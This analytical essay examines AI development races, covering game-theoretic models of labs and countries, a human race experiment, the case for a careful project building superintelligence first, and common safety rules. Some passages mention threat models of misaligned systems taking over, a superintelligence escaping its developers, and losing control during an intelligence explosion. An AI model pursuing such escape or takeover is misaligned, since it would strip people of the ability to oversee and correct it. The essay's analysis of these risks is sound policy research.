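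The result depends on two stated assumptions, that the winner takes everything and that both sides suffer equally if the AGI fails. It also depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. With a prize of $10 trillion and a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the first to deploy can expect to lose $13 trillion and the second $20 trillion. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. So a country that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, which makes the suicide region a trust dilemma.

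Tan would reply that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. He thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a trust dilemma a pause can work without changing the payoffs, and Tan comes close to granting this when he discusses monitoring. If a country can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy an AGI for a long time, it can put safety first. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could do harm, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

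The result is also weaker if the loser gets part of the prize, but that share has to be surprisingly large to prevent a race. With the same numbers and a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, rivals would still race for any prize above $6.25 trillion if the loser got 40 per cent of it. They wait until deployment is good for both of them together only if the loser's share is at least about 49 per cent.

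Tan also considers a developer that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 80 per cent safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, it sees a benefit of $10 trillion in going first. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AGI earned nothing. The people most worried about a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, and both rivals may reason this way even though at most one of them can have the safer system.

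Tan predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The evidence so far is mixed. The break-ins of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work, but neither company thought it was about to deploy an AGI, which is when he expects competitive pressure to be greatest.

### What people do in an AI race game

All of these models assume that the players calculate well or at least copy those who do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE race. They recruited 471 participants through a website for paid studies. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

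The participants played in anonymous pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more money. They could see each other's previous choice and position. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

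In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 7 each on average. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The game was therefore as decisive as a race can be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting in such a race.

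The maximum risk made less difference than Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time in a group added later with a maximum of 10 per cent. Participants' willingness to gamble, which the researchers had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers had registered both hypotheses in advance, and they report that both failed.

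They then looked for other patterns and found that players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by between a quarter and a third, depending on whether the analysis allowed for first-round choices. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048).

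The paper's title gives falling behind more weight than the data support. The estimated effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, the effects of position and of the opponent's last move both fall just short of statistical significance. There is moderately good evidence that people respond to reckless opponents by being reckless themselves, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

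The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can show how people behave when they compete but not that competition lowers caution. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got more of the prize, but those results varied with the rules and the participants.

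Companies and governments differ from these players in many ways. The players, 44 per cent of whom were from South Africa, played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. They risked only their own winnings and had no engineers to warn them, no regulator and no reputation to protect. Directors have more to lose, but most of the harm from their decisions can fall on outsiders.

Companies also have less information than the players, who knew for certain whether their opponent had just chosen Safe. A developer can see a rival's new model but usually has to guess whether the rival skipped any tests. If it assumes the worst, it may respond to recklessness that never happened.

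## The case for building safe AI first, and the conditions it needs

Plenty of people at AI companies know that racing makes developers careless and still think that a careful project should try to win. If they dropped out, the race would go on without them, and the winner would be somebody who worries less. Spelled out, their argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever the careful project does.
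2. The careful project would build a safer system, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise be first.
3. The first builder can protect the world from dangerous systems that others build later.
4. Going fast enough to win won't make the careful project careless.
5. The careful project's speed won't make its rivals faster.

Few advocates defend all five. Most concentrate on how bad it would be to lose.

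### Four versions of the argument

OpenAI's 2018 charter set out a modest version of this strategy. The company would try to build safe AGI, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. It thought it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome, because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

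The promise follows naturally from the argument. A company that only wants superintelligence to be safe shouldn't mind losing to another careful company.

The argument in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is mainly about research. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to retrain a model and look inside it, which they can't do as ordinary customers. So at least one organisation that puts safety first should have leading models of its own. Anthropic admitted that this is a difficult trade-off, since its work might speed up the technology it worried about.

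In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this strategy to governments. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and democratic allies joining. The project would be far enough ahead of the authoritarian powers that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. It would then use superintelligence to protect power grids and armies from hackers, prepare defences against new biological weapons, shut down dangerous systems produced by careless projects, and stop countries such as North Korea and Iran from arming themselves with superintelligence.

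Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority to exert pressure, while offering a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it.

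OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's essay are mostly about the danger of an unsafe system. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are at least as worried about a system that works perfectly for a dictatorship. This second worry limits what a careful project can do when it is losing. A company can step aside for a rival that is better at safety, but a democracy that fears Chinese domination won't do that for China, however good Chinese engineers are at safety.

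### Whether anyone else is about to build it

"Somebody will build it" could mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it before the careful project finishes its safety work. Only a rival who could finish that soon gives the project a reason to hurry. At least twice in the twentieth century, American scientists hurried because they wrongly believed they had such a rival.

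In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and many of the physicists who later joined the Manhattan Project had fled Hitler, so they had good reason to fear a German bomb. But by June 1942 the German leadership had decided against a full-scale programme, because it would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also couldn't rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

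The Americans didn't know that Germany had dropped out of the race, and in the peak year they spent about 0.4 per cent of their national income on building a bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left the project, but none of his colleagues followed him. Germany surrendered the next May, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August.

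The second mistake was about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. The US Air Force and the CIA then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by about 1960, perhaps sooner, and thousands later in the decade. A few hundred could have destroyed most of America's bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, didn't join the pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to draw on it.

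In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. But the supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", had already helped to justify an American crash programme, and most people went on believing in it because officials classified the new estimate so highly.

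Both mistakes were understandable. A Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been terrible, and in 1941 nobody could rule it out. Intelligence services also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it needed four years after the war. The first two cases show that capable people can wrongly believe for years that they are in a race, and that secrecy makes the error harder to correct, though two cases are too few to estimate how often such beliefs are wrong.

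AI companies are plainly racing each other. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could never afford to train a leading model, but it seems likely that some company will build superintelligence if it is possible and no government stops them.

There is much less evidence of a race between governments. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that developers publish many leading models for anyone to download. None of this would be likely in an all-out contest. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would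 be odd if it were desperate to beat China. The premise that somebody else is close is therefore weak when a government applies it to China, though quite strong when a company applies it to other companies.

### Who the careful one is

Every serious competitor claims to be more careful than the others. OpenAI's founders wanted AGI to be safe. Several people who had worked there then founded Anthropic because they wanted an organisation that gave safety more weight. Each group may have been sincere, and may even have been right about its competitors. But the strategy was supposed to put one careful project in the lead, and it has added at least two fast developers to the race. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors raise the risk.

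Even if all the leading projects are careful, one of them may still launch a dangerous system by honest mistake. Suppose five projects could each launch a superintelligence, any launch would be a disaster, and each project has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that launching is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten projects, it is 89 per cent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody.

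If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance of disaster would fall to about 6 per cent. In practice the difference would be smaller, because projects that read the same research often make the same mistakes. Still, the curse is a good reason for a confident project to doubt itself. If four competent rivals have seen similar evidence and held back, the fifth has probably missed something. In a race this warning tends to disappear, because a rival that is behind has nothing to launch yet, and nobody can tell whether it would have held back.

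Rendall and colleagues describe a more hopeful counterpart to the curse. If one state finds a way to control superintelligence and shares it, other states will probably adopt it, since none wants to lose control of its own system. One careful project can therefore help a good deal even if it isn't the first to build superintelligence.

How much it matters who wins also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic distinguishes three possibilities. In the easy case, existing methods are already close to sufficient, and a less careful rival would probably manage too. In the hard case, nobody can control a system much smarter than people, so it makes no difference who builds one, and nobody should. In the intermediate case, a lot of work can make the system safe, so it would be very valuable for the careful project to win.

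For misalignment, the argument for going first works only if making AI safe is moderately hard. If it is much harder than that, Anthropic plans to collect evidence of the danger and help persuade the world to stop. That plan is reasonable, but Anthropic also warns that the hard case may look just like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. A project in a race would be under great pressure to conclude that it was in the easy case.

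### Staying careful at speed

A project that starts out careful may not stay that way. The best evidence that it is still careful is what it gives up for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since it gave others the chance to launch first. But Anthropic had no large business to protect at the time, and it has since withdrawn a promise to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough.

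OpenAI does not appear to have given up anything to keep its promise to step aside. It repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but it decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and a company can almost always find some fault with a competitor. In April 2026, its chief executive published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The new statement omits the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by that charter.

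Aschenbrenner wants the careful side to win, but he doesn't trust the companies either. He writes that competition could push all of them to race through the most dangerous period, and that so far they haven't shown the competence or seriousness the job requires. He would put the government in charge, although he admits he isn't confident it would do well.

A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their paper, helps show what staying careful involves. A project's *capability frontier* is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. The project is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

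A project can do three things to keep the frontier of AI capability within the range it can handle safely. It can extend that range through safety research. It can use *risk evaluation*, meaning tests and forecasts, to estimate how close the frontier is to the limit. And it can maintain *capability restraint*, the ability to slow down or stop when the frontier gets too close. Without restraint, much of the project's other safety work loses its value, because learning that a system is dangerous helps little if the project will deploy it anyway. Some protective methods also work only up to a certain level of capability, so a project that relies on them has to be able to stop there.

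A race weakens restraint and may also weaken safety research. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A company in a race will also want its best people and AI systems to work on beating competitors. Advocates of speed reply that safety research needs advanced models. That may well be true, but it supports Bostrom's plan of reaching AGI and then pausing, which a project in a close race can't carry out.

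### How long a lead lasts

Carlsmith's model also gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. In an invented example, a rival's AI improves by 10 points a month, while the careful project's safety research extends its safety range by 6 points a month. Once the careful project reaches the limit of its range, it can safely improve by only 6 points a month, so the rival gains 4 points on it every month. If the careful project is two months, or 20 points, ahead when it reaches that limit, the rival catches up five months later.

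More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the rival improves at a rate of *c* and the safety range grows at a rate of *s*, the project can stay within its safety range and in front for

L × c / (c − s) months

If the project has to stop completely, *s* is zero and the time is just *L*. If safety research advances by 9 points a month, a two-month lead lasts 20 months. Raising that rate from 6 points to 8 doubles the time from five months to ten, as doubling the lead would. A project that aims to be first and safe might therefore do better to hire safety researchers than to buy more chips.

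Actual leads are short. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top place among AI models changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. In the example, a seven-week lead would last about four months, but a project that had to stop completely would have only the seven weeks. Aschenbrenner imagines the leaders of his government project wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because their safety tests look ambiguous. A typical leading company would lose its lead before that delay ended.

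American developers are further ahead of Chinese ones than they are of each other. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and they trail the best closed models by roughly four months to a year. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because a Chinese developer might keep its best model to itself. But if it is about right, the United States as a whole could delay for longer without losing its lead than any single American company could. Aschenbrenner sees this too, and notes that the Western companies would have to coordinate before any of them could use the lead to work on safety.

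These comparisons cover only released models, so the true lead may be different. It could be longer if the leading company has a much better unreleased model, or shorter if its rivals do. A small lead could also grow quickly if AI starts to do most of the work of AI research.

Followers have other ways to catch up. They can train on the answers of the leader's model, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so it may take more effort to push the frontier forward than to reach it. They can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at around two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the best-funded state spies.

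### What the winner could protect

Building safe AI first does not help the careful project if somebody else builds a dangerous superintelligence a few months later and nobody can do anything about it. So the strategy works only if the winner uses its lead to protect everyone, and there are two rather different ways to do so.

One option is for the winner to make the world harder to attack. It could use its lead to fix software before attackers caught up, as AISI suggests defenders can do now, and to develop vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks. Nobody has to obey the winner for this to work. But it takes time, because hospitals and power companies have to install the fixes. It would also be much less useful against another superintelligence that had escaped from its developers.

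A project that builds safe AI first might also try to stop dangerous projects from going ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan includes enforcing nonproliferation and shutting down rogue systems. This would require a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to one, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to get it. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and a superintelligence that designs an excellent drone still needs factories to build it.

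They acknowledge that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, could create a large gap. But a project going through one would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that can't control its AI has no strategic advantage.

Enforcement could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. If a careful American project announced that it would soon be able to shut down any superintelligence it considered unsafe, the Chinese government would see a threat to China's AI, and perhaps to its army. The project would intend the announcement to be reassuring, but promising to use the power only against dangerous systems wouldn't help much, because the project alone would decide which systems were dangerous.

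Aschenbrenner expects sabotage and perhaps outright attack, and wants data centres protected against both. Rendall and colleagues think his account leaves too much out. As they read him, he assumes that China wouldn't start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and that America could then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules or overthrow it with tolerable losses.

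Both sides' nuclear weapons might not deter a war, since governments have accepted the risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way satellites count missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One might have secretly hacked the other's forces. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two powers might fight over anyway.

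Unless a small lead gives the winner power over others, the winner can't stop the next dangerous project. But that power would give the others a strong reason to attack before the winner can use it. The winner could reduce this risk by sticking to defences it was willing to share. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials could do this safely because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for them too.

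Even a winner that could block every later project would still face other dangers. Of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, technical success in aligning AI removes only one, a takeover by misaligned systems. The winner's own leaders could still misuse their AI, and a frightened rival could still go to war. Rapid change could damage one institution after another until society stopped working. People could also hand over more and more decisions to obedient machines, because anyone who didn't would lose out to those who did. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, negotiations and new habits, which don't develop faster just because computers do.

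### Whether racing creates the race

The case for building safe AI first assumes that the careful project's speed won't make its rivals faster, and this premise gets the least attention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends heavily on denying it. They address governments and argue from national self-interest, so a reader doesn't have to care about other countries to accept their conclusion. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and change them in three steps. Each number is the payoff to one country, and higher is better.

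| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the dangers of a race makes the outcome worse, but racing is still each country's best choice. When they lower the value of racing alone to 3, they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer better in every case. It is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race.

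Their conclusion therefore depends on the bottom row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5. Countries that hold back together could agree on safety rules, share research and make war less likely. This turns the game into a trust dilemma, in which a country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one in three. Katzke and Futerman reached the same type of game through different reasoning, with a lower threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so readers should not take the one-in-three threshold literally.

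The paper mentions, but sets aside, a possibility that might strengthen its case, which is that extinction could be much worse than living under a victorious rival. If so, a race between two countries might be worth less than 0, and a country should hold back even if it was certain that its rival was racing, unless the rival was likely to cause the same catastrophe by itself.

Their stronger point doesn't depend on the last row. The usual analysis of these games assumes that neither side's choice affects the other's. But a country that sees its rival racing towards superintelligence will probably race too. Suppose China would race with a probability of 10 per cent if America held back, and 90 per cent if America raced. Even with the payoffs in the top row, holding back is then worth 2.7 to America on average, and racing is worth only 2.2. If the probability that China would race even if America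 held back is 30 per cent instead, holding back is worth 2.1, and racing becomes slightly better. So even a country that accepts the advocates' payoffs should hold back if its own choice has a large enough effect on its rival's.

Nobody knows how large that effect is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would make a rival substantially less likely to race, and they give sensible reasons but no estimate. Some Chinese companies would probably continue at full speed whatever the US government did, because they are competing for customers. The argument also applies better to governments than to companies. If one of four fast-moving American companies slowed down, the main change for the other three would be having one fewer competitor.

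Countries that don't want to race but don't trust each other could try deterrence instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each country threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. It might allow more time for safety work, but better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that an enemy can target. If data centres also became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes. The scheme also works only if every government understands it, including one that doesn't take superintelligence seriously and doesn't see why its rival is alarmed.

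In October 2026 the same two authors and Matthew Rendall published a paper on the triple risk of a race: that a country loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that the winner loses control of its AI. The first risk is easy to forget. At most one country can win, so American advocates of racing should compare holding back with a race that America might lose, against an opponent that America's own racing had sped up. They tend instead to compare holding back with racing and winning.

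Rendall and colleagues also describe how a country that is losing could make war more likely. If it feared that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear weapons, it might let a computer decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step toward this. Such a computer would have little time to check whether a warning was real, and an enemy might be able to fool it. The careful project could frighten another country into building such a system even if it had excellent engineers and no aggressive plans.

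The paper's argument about losing control is its most important and least certain. The paper quotes a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That uncertainty doesn't favour racing, since the race would be over before anyone had settled the question. The paper's recommendation would take fairly little to carry out, because the United States could work on safety and publish the results without waiting for China to agree to anything. This would make a Chinese superintelligence somewhat less dangerous and show that America wasn't trying to win whatever the consequences.

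### When the strategy would be sound

A careful project would have a good reason to go first if it could name a rival and produce evidence that the rival would otherwise build a much more dangerous system before the safety work was finished. A general feeling that someone must be close isn't enough. The project would also have to keep checking on the rival and slow down if it gave up, which the Manhattan Project didn't do when Germany gave up trying to build a bomb.

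A project trying to build safe AI first would need a lead longer than the remaining safety work takes. With seven weeks between companies, this is realistic only if very little work remains or safety research is advancing almost as fast as AI itself. A country with a lead of most of a year has a better chance, as long as its own companies don't use up that time competing with each other. In either case, the project has to protect its model weights well enough to still have the lead when it needs it.

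Someone who gains nothing from a launch would need the power to prevent it. A project's own leaders are badly placed to decide whether to launch, since their optimism is probably part of the reason they are ahead of other projects. It would help if they had to convince a few competent outsiders, ideally including people from other projects, and if they had written down beforehand which test results would make them stop.

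The project would need a plan for the months after it had won that didn't require everybody else to submit. Its rivals would also have to be going about as fast as they could already, so that its own speed did little to accelerate them. This last condition is probably close to true of American AI companies, but probably not of the Chinese government, which could respond to an American sprint by going as fast as it can.

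A project that only wants to stay ahead of criminals and terrorists comes closest to meeting these conditions. It is months ahead of them, it can help fix the world's software without threatening any government, and it can't provoke them into training a superintelligence because they could never afford to. But its existing lead is enough for this, so it doesn't need to be the first to build superintelligence.

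## Slowing down alone and slowing down together

A careful project can slow down alone and hope that its rivals do the same, or it can press for a *common rule*, a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every competing project. The economist Li Gan (2026) compares the two options in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three AI companies.

### What a month of delay is worth

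The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the labs go at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so anything they learn before then is valuable.

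Gan adds up the danger over time into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, or 139 points of one hundredth each, which makes a catastrophe 75 per cent likely. Lowering H by one point raises the chance of survival by about 1 per cent of its previous value.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as a single lab's business. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

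If one lab slows down just enough to arrive a month later, it loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. To make up for this, its delay has to lower H by 2.75 points. Because its own system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, it will accept the delay only if a month's delay at all three labs would lower H by three times as much, or about 8.3 points.

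Under a common rule, all three labs arrive a month later, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The only cost is the 0.25 per cent for later money, and the reduction in danger at every lab counts. The two hurdles break down like this:

| Points of H that a month's delay must remove | Racing lab | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| To make up for later money | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Because a lab ignores the harm to the others | 0.50 | 0 |
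| Because of the contest for the prize | 7.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8.3 | 0.25 |

The racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high, which makes an enormous difference to how fast the labs go.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
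| Three labs, no advantage in being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

After 69 months, the 0.06 per cent of computing power that a lab spends on capability is more than its entire stock at the start, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and has by then grown almost 3,000-fold. The common rule also earns the labs the most money in total. It doesn't account for harm to anyone else, so a rule that also protected the public might be stricter.

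A government that could enforce the rule for only one extra year would get about 40 per cent of the benefit. That is a large share, but the risk of catastrophe would still be high, at 47 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of the problem is due to the prize, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the advantage of being early closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the advantage of being early would then close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The two causes amplify each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates is also more willing to take risks for the prize.

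### One lab slows down by itself

If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent and the others remain free to choose, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If one lab cuts only to 10 per cent, the risk is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do so.

Most of this improvement comes from the restrained lab's own system. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the risk would have been about 61 per cent. The rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor almost out of the contest, each already has a better chance of winning the prize and gains slightly less from hurrying.

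In Gan's model, restraint by one lab helps even though the others keep going. But its three labs are identical, including in how good they are at safety. People running a careful project usually worry that if they slow down, someone worse at safety will win, and the model can't show how serious that danger is.

The model also leaves out how one company's example can influence others. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei on how Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread better testing, but it would probably work poorly for slowing down, because a rival that also slowed down would gain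 recruits but lose customers. thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to run both races, and that it could set an example just as well from second place.

### When delay doesn't help

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to learn something. If safety research achieved nothing, each extra month of delay in Gan's model would only add a month with dangerous systems in use. The labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. A pause in training leaves existing models running, so at first it removes only part of the danger.

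Delay is less useful when takeoff is very fast. At the racing speed, with the usual 18-month takeoff, an extra month removes 10.8 points of hazard through better knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure, a net reduction of 8.2 points. If the same total danger is spread over nine months instead, the extra month removes 11.0 points and adds 6.4, a net reduction of only 4.6.

Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for everyone, including itself. He acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. His analysis also covers only catastrophe from misalignment, not misuse. Immediate publication would give malicious groups the findings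 on the same day as everyone else, and defenders would lose the few months they now have to prepare.

The inputs to all these calculations are assumptions. The 18 months, the three labs and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the size of the prize himself. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the value of a head start to make the model produce that result. The 7.5 points for the prize are therefore the amount needed to make the labs race that fast in the model, and they don't measure how much any real company wants to win.

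With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7 points, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though the survey question doesn't assume a full-speed takeoff. Readers can reasonably trust the direction of the results much more than the numbers. A common rule does better than one lab's restraint because labs share the danger but not the prize, which seems true of the actual industry.

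### Whether companies could hold back without a regulator

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole takeoff and can't respond if another breaks a promise. Every lab would therefore gain by cheating, so a voluntary agreement fails. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and find that voluntary restraint can sometimes last.

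In their model, safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the fastest speed at which AI can advance. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety. Once one does, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are two thresholds:

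- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety;
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing isn't.

The lower threshold is the extra growth that both firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than this, both prefer to race. The upper threshold is the extra growth that a firm gets by racing against a rival that always races. If the danger is larger than this, a firm would rather hold back for a while, even if its rival doesn't.

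For example, suppose α is 60 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety advances half as fast as AI can. The firms will then race if the danger is below 20 per cent a year, and may race if it is between 20 and 30 per cent. They accept this much danger because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

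Between the thresholds, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because the outcome depends on what its rival does after catching up. In the stable form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the follower catches up, and then both advance together. The strategy of building safe AI first depends on keeping a lead, so a project following it would have to give up that lead to take part in this kind of restraint.

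The leader may also refuse to wait if AI is already too far ahead of safety, because waiting would mean giving up years of growth while existing systems remained dangerous. Companies that intend to hold back later may therefore find it harder the longer they put it off.

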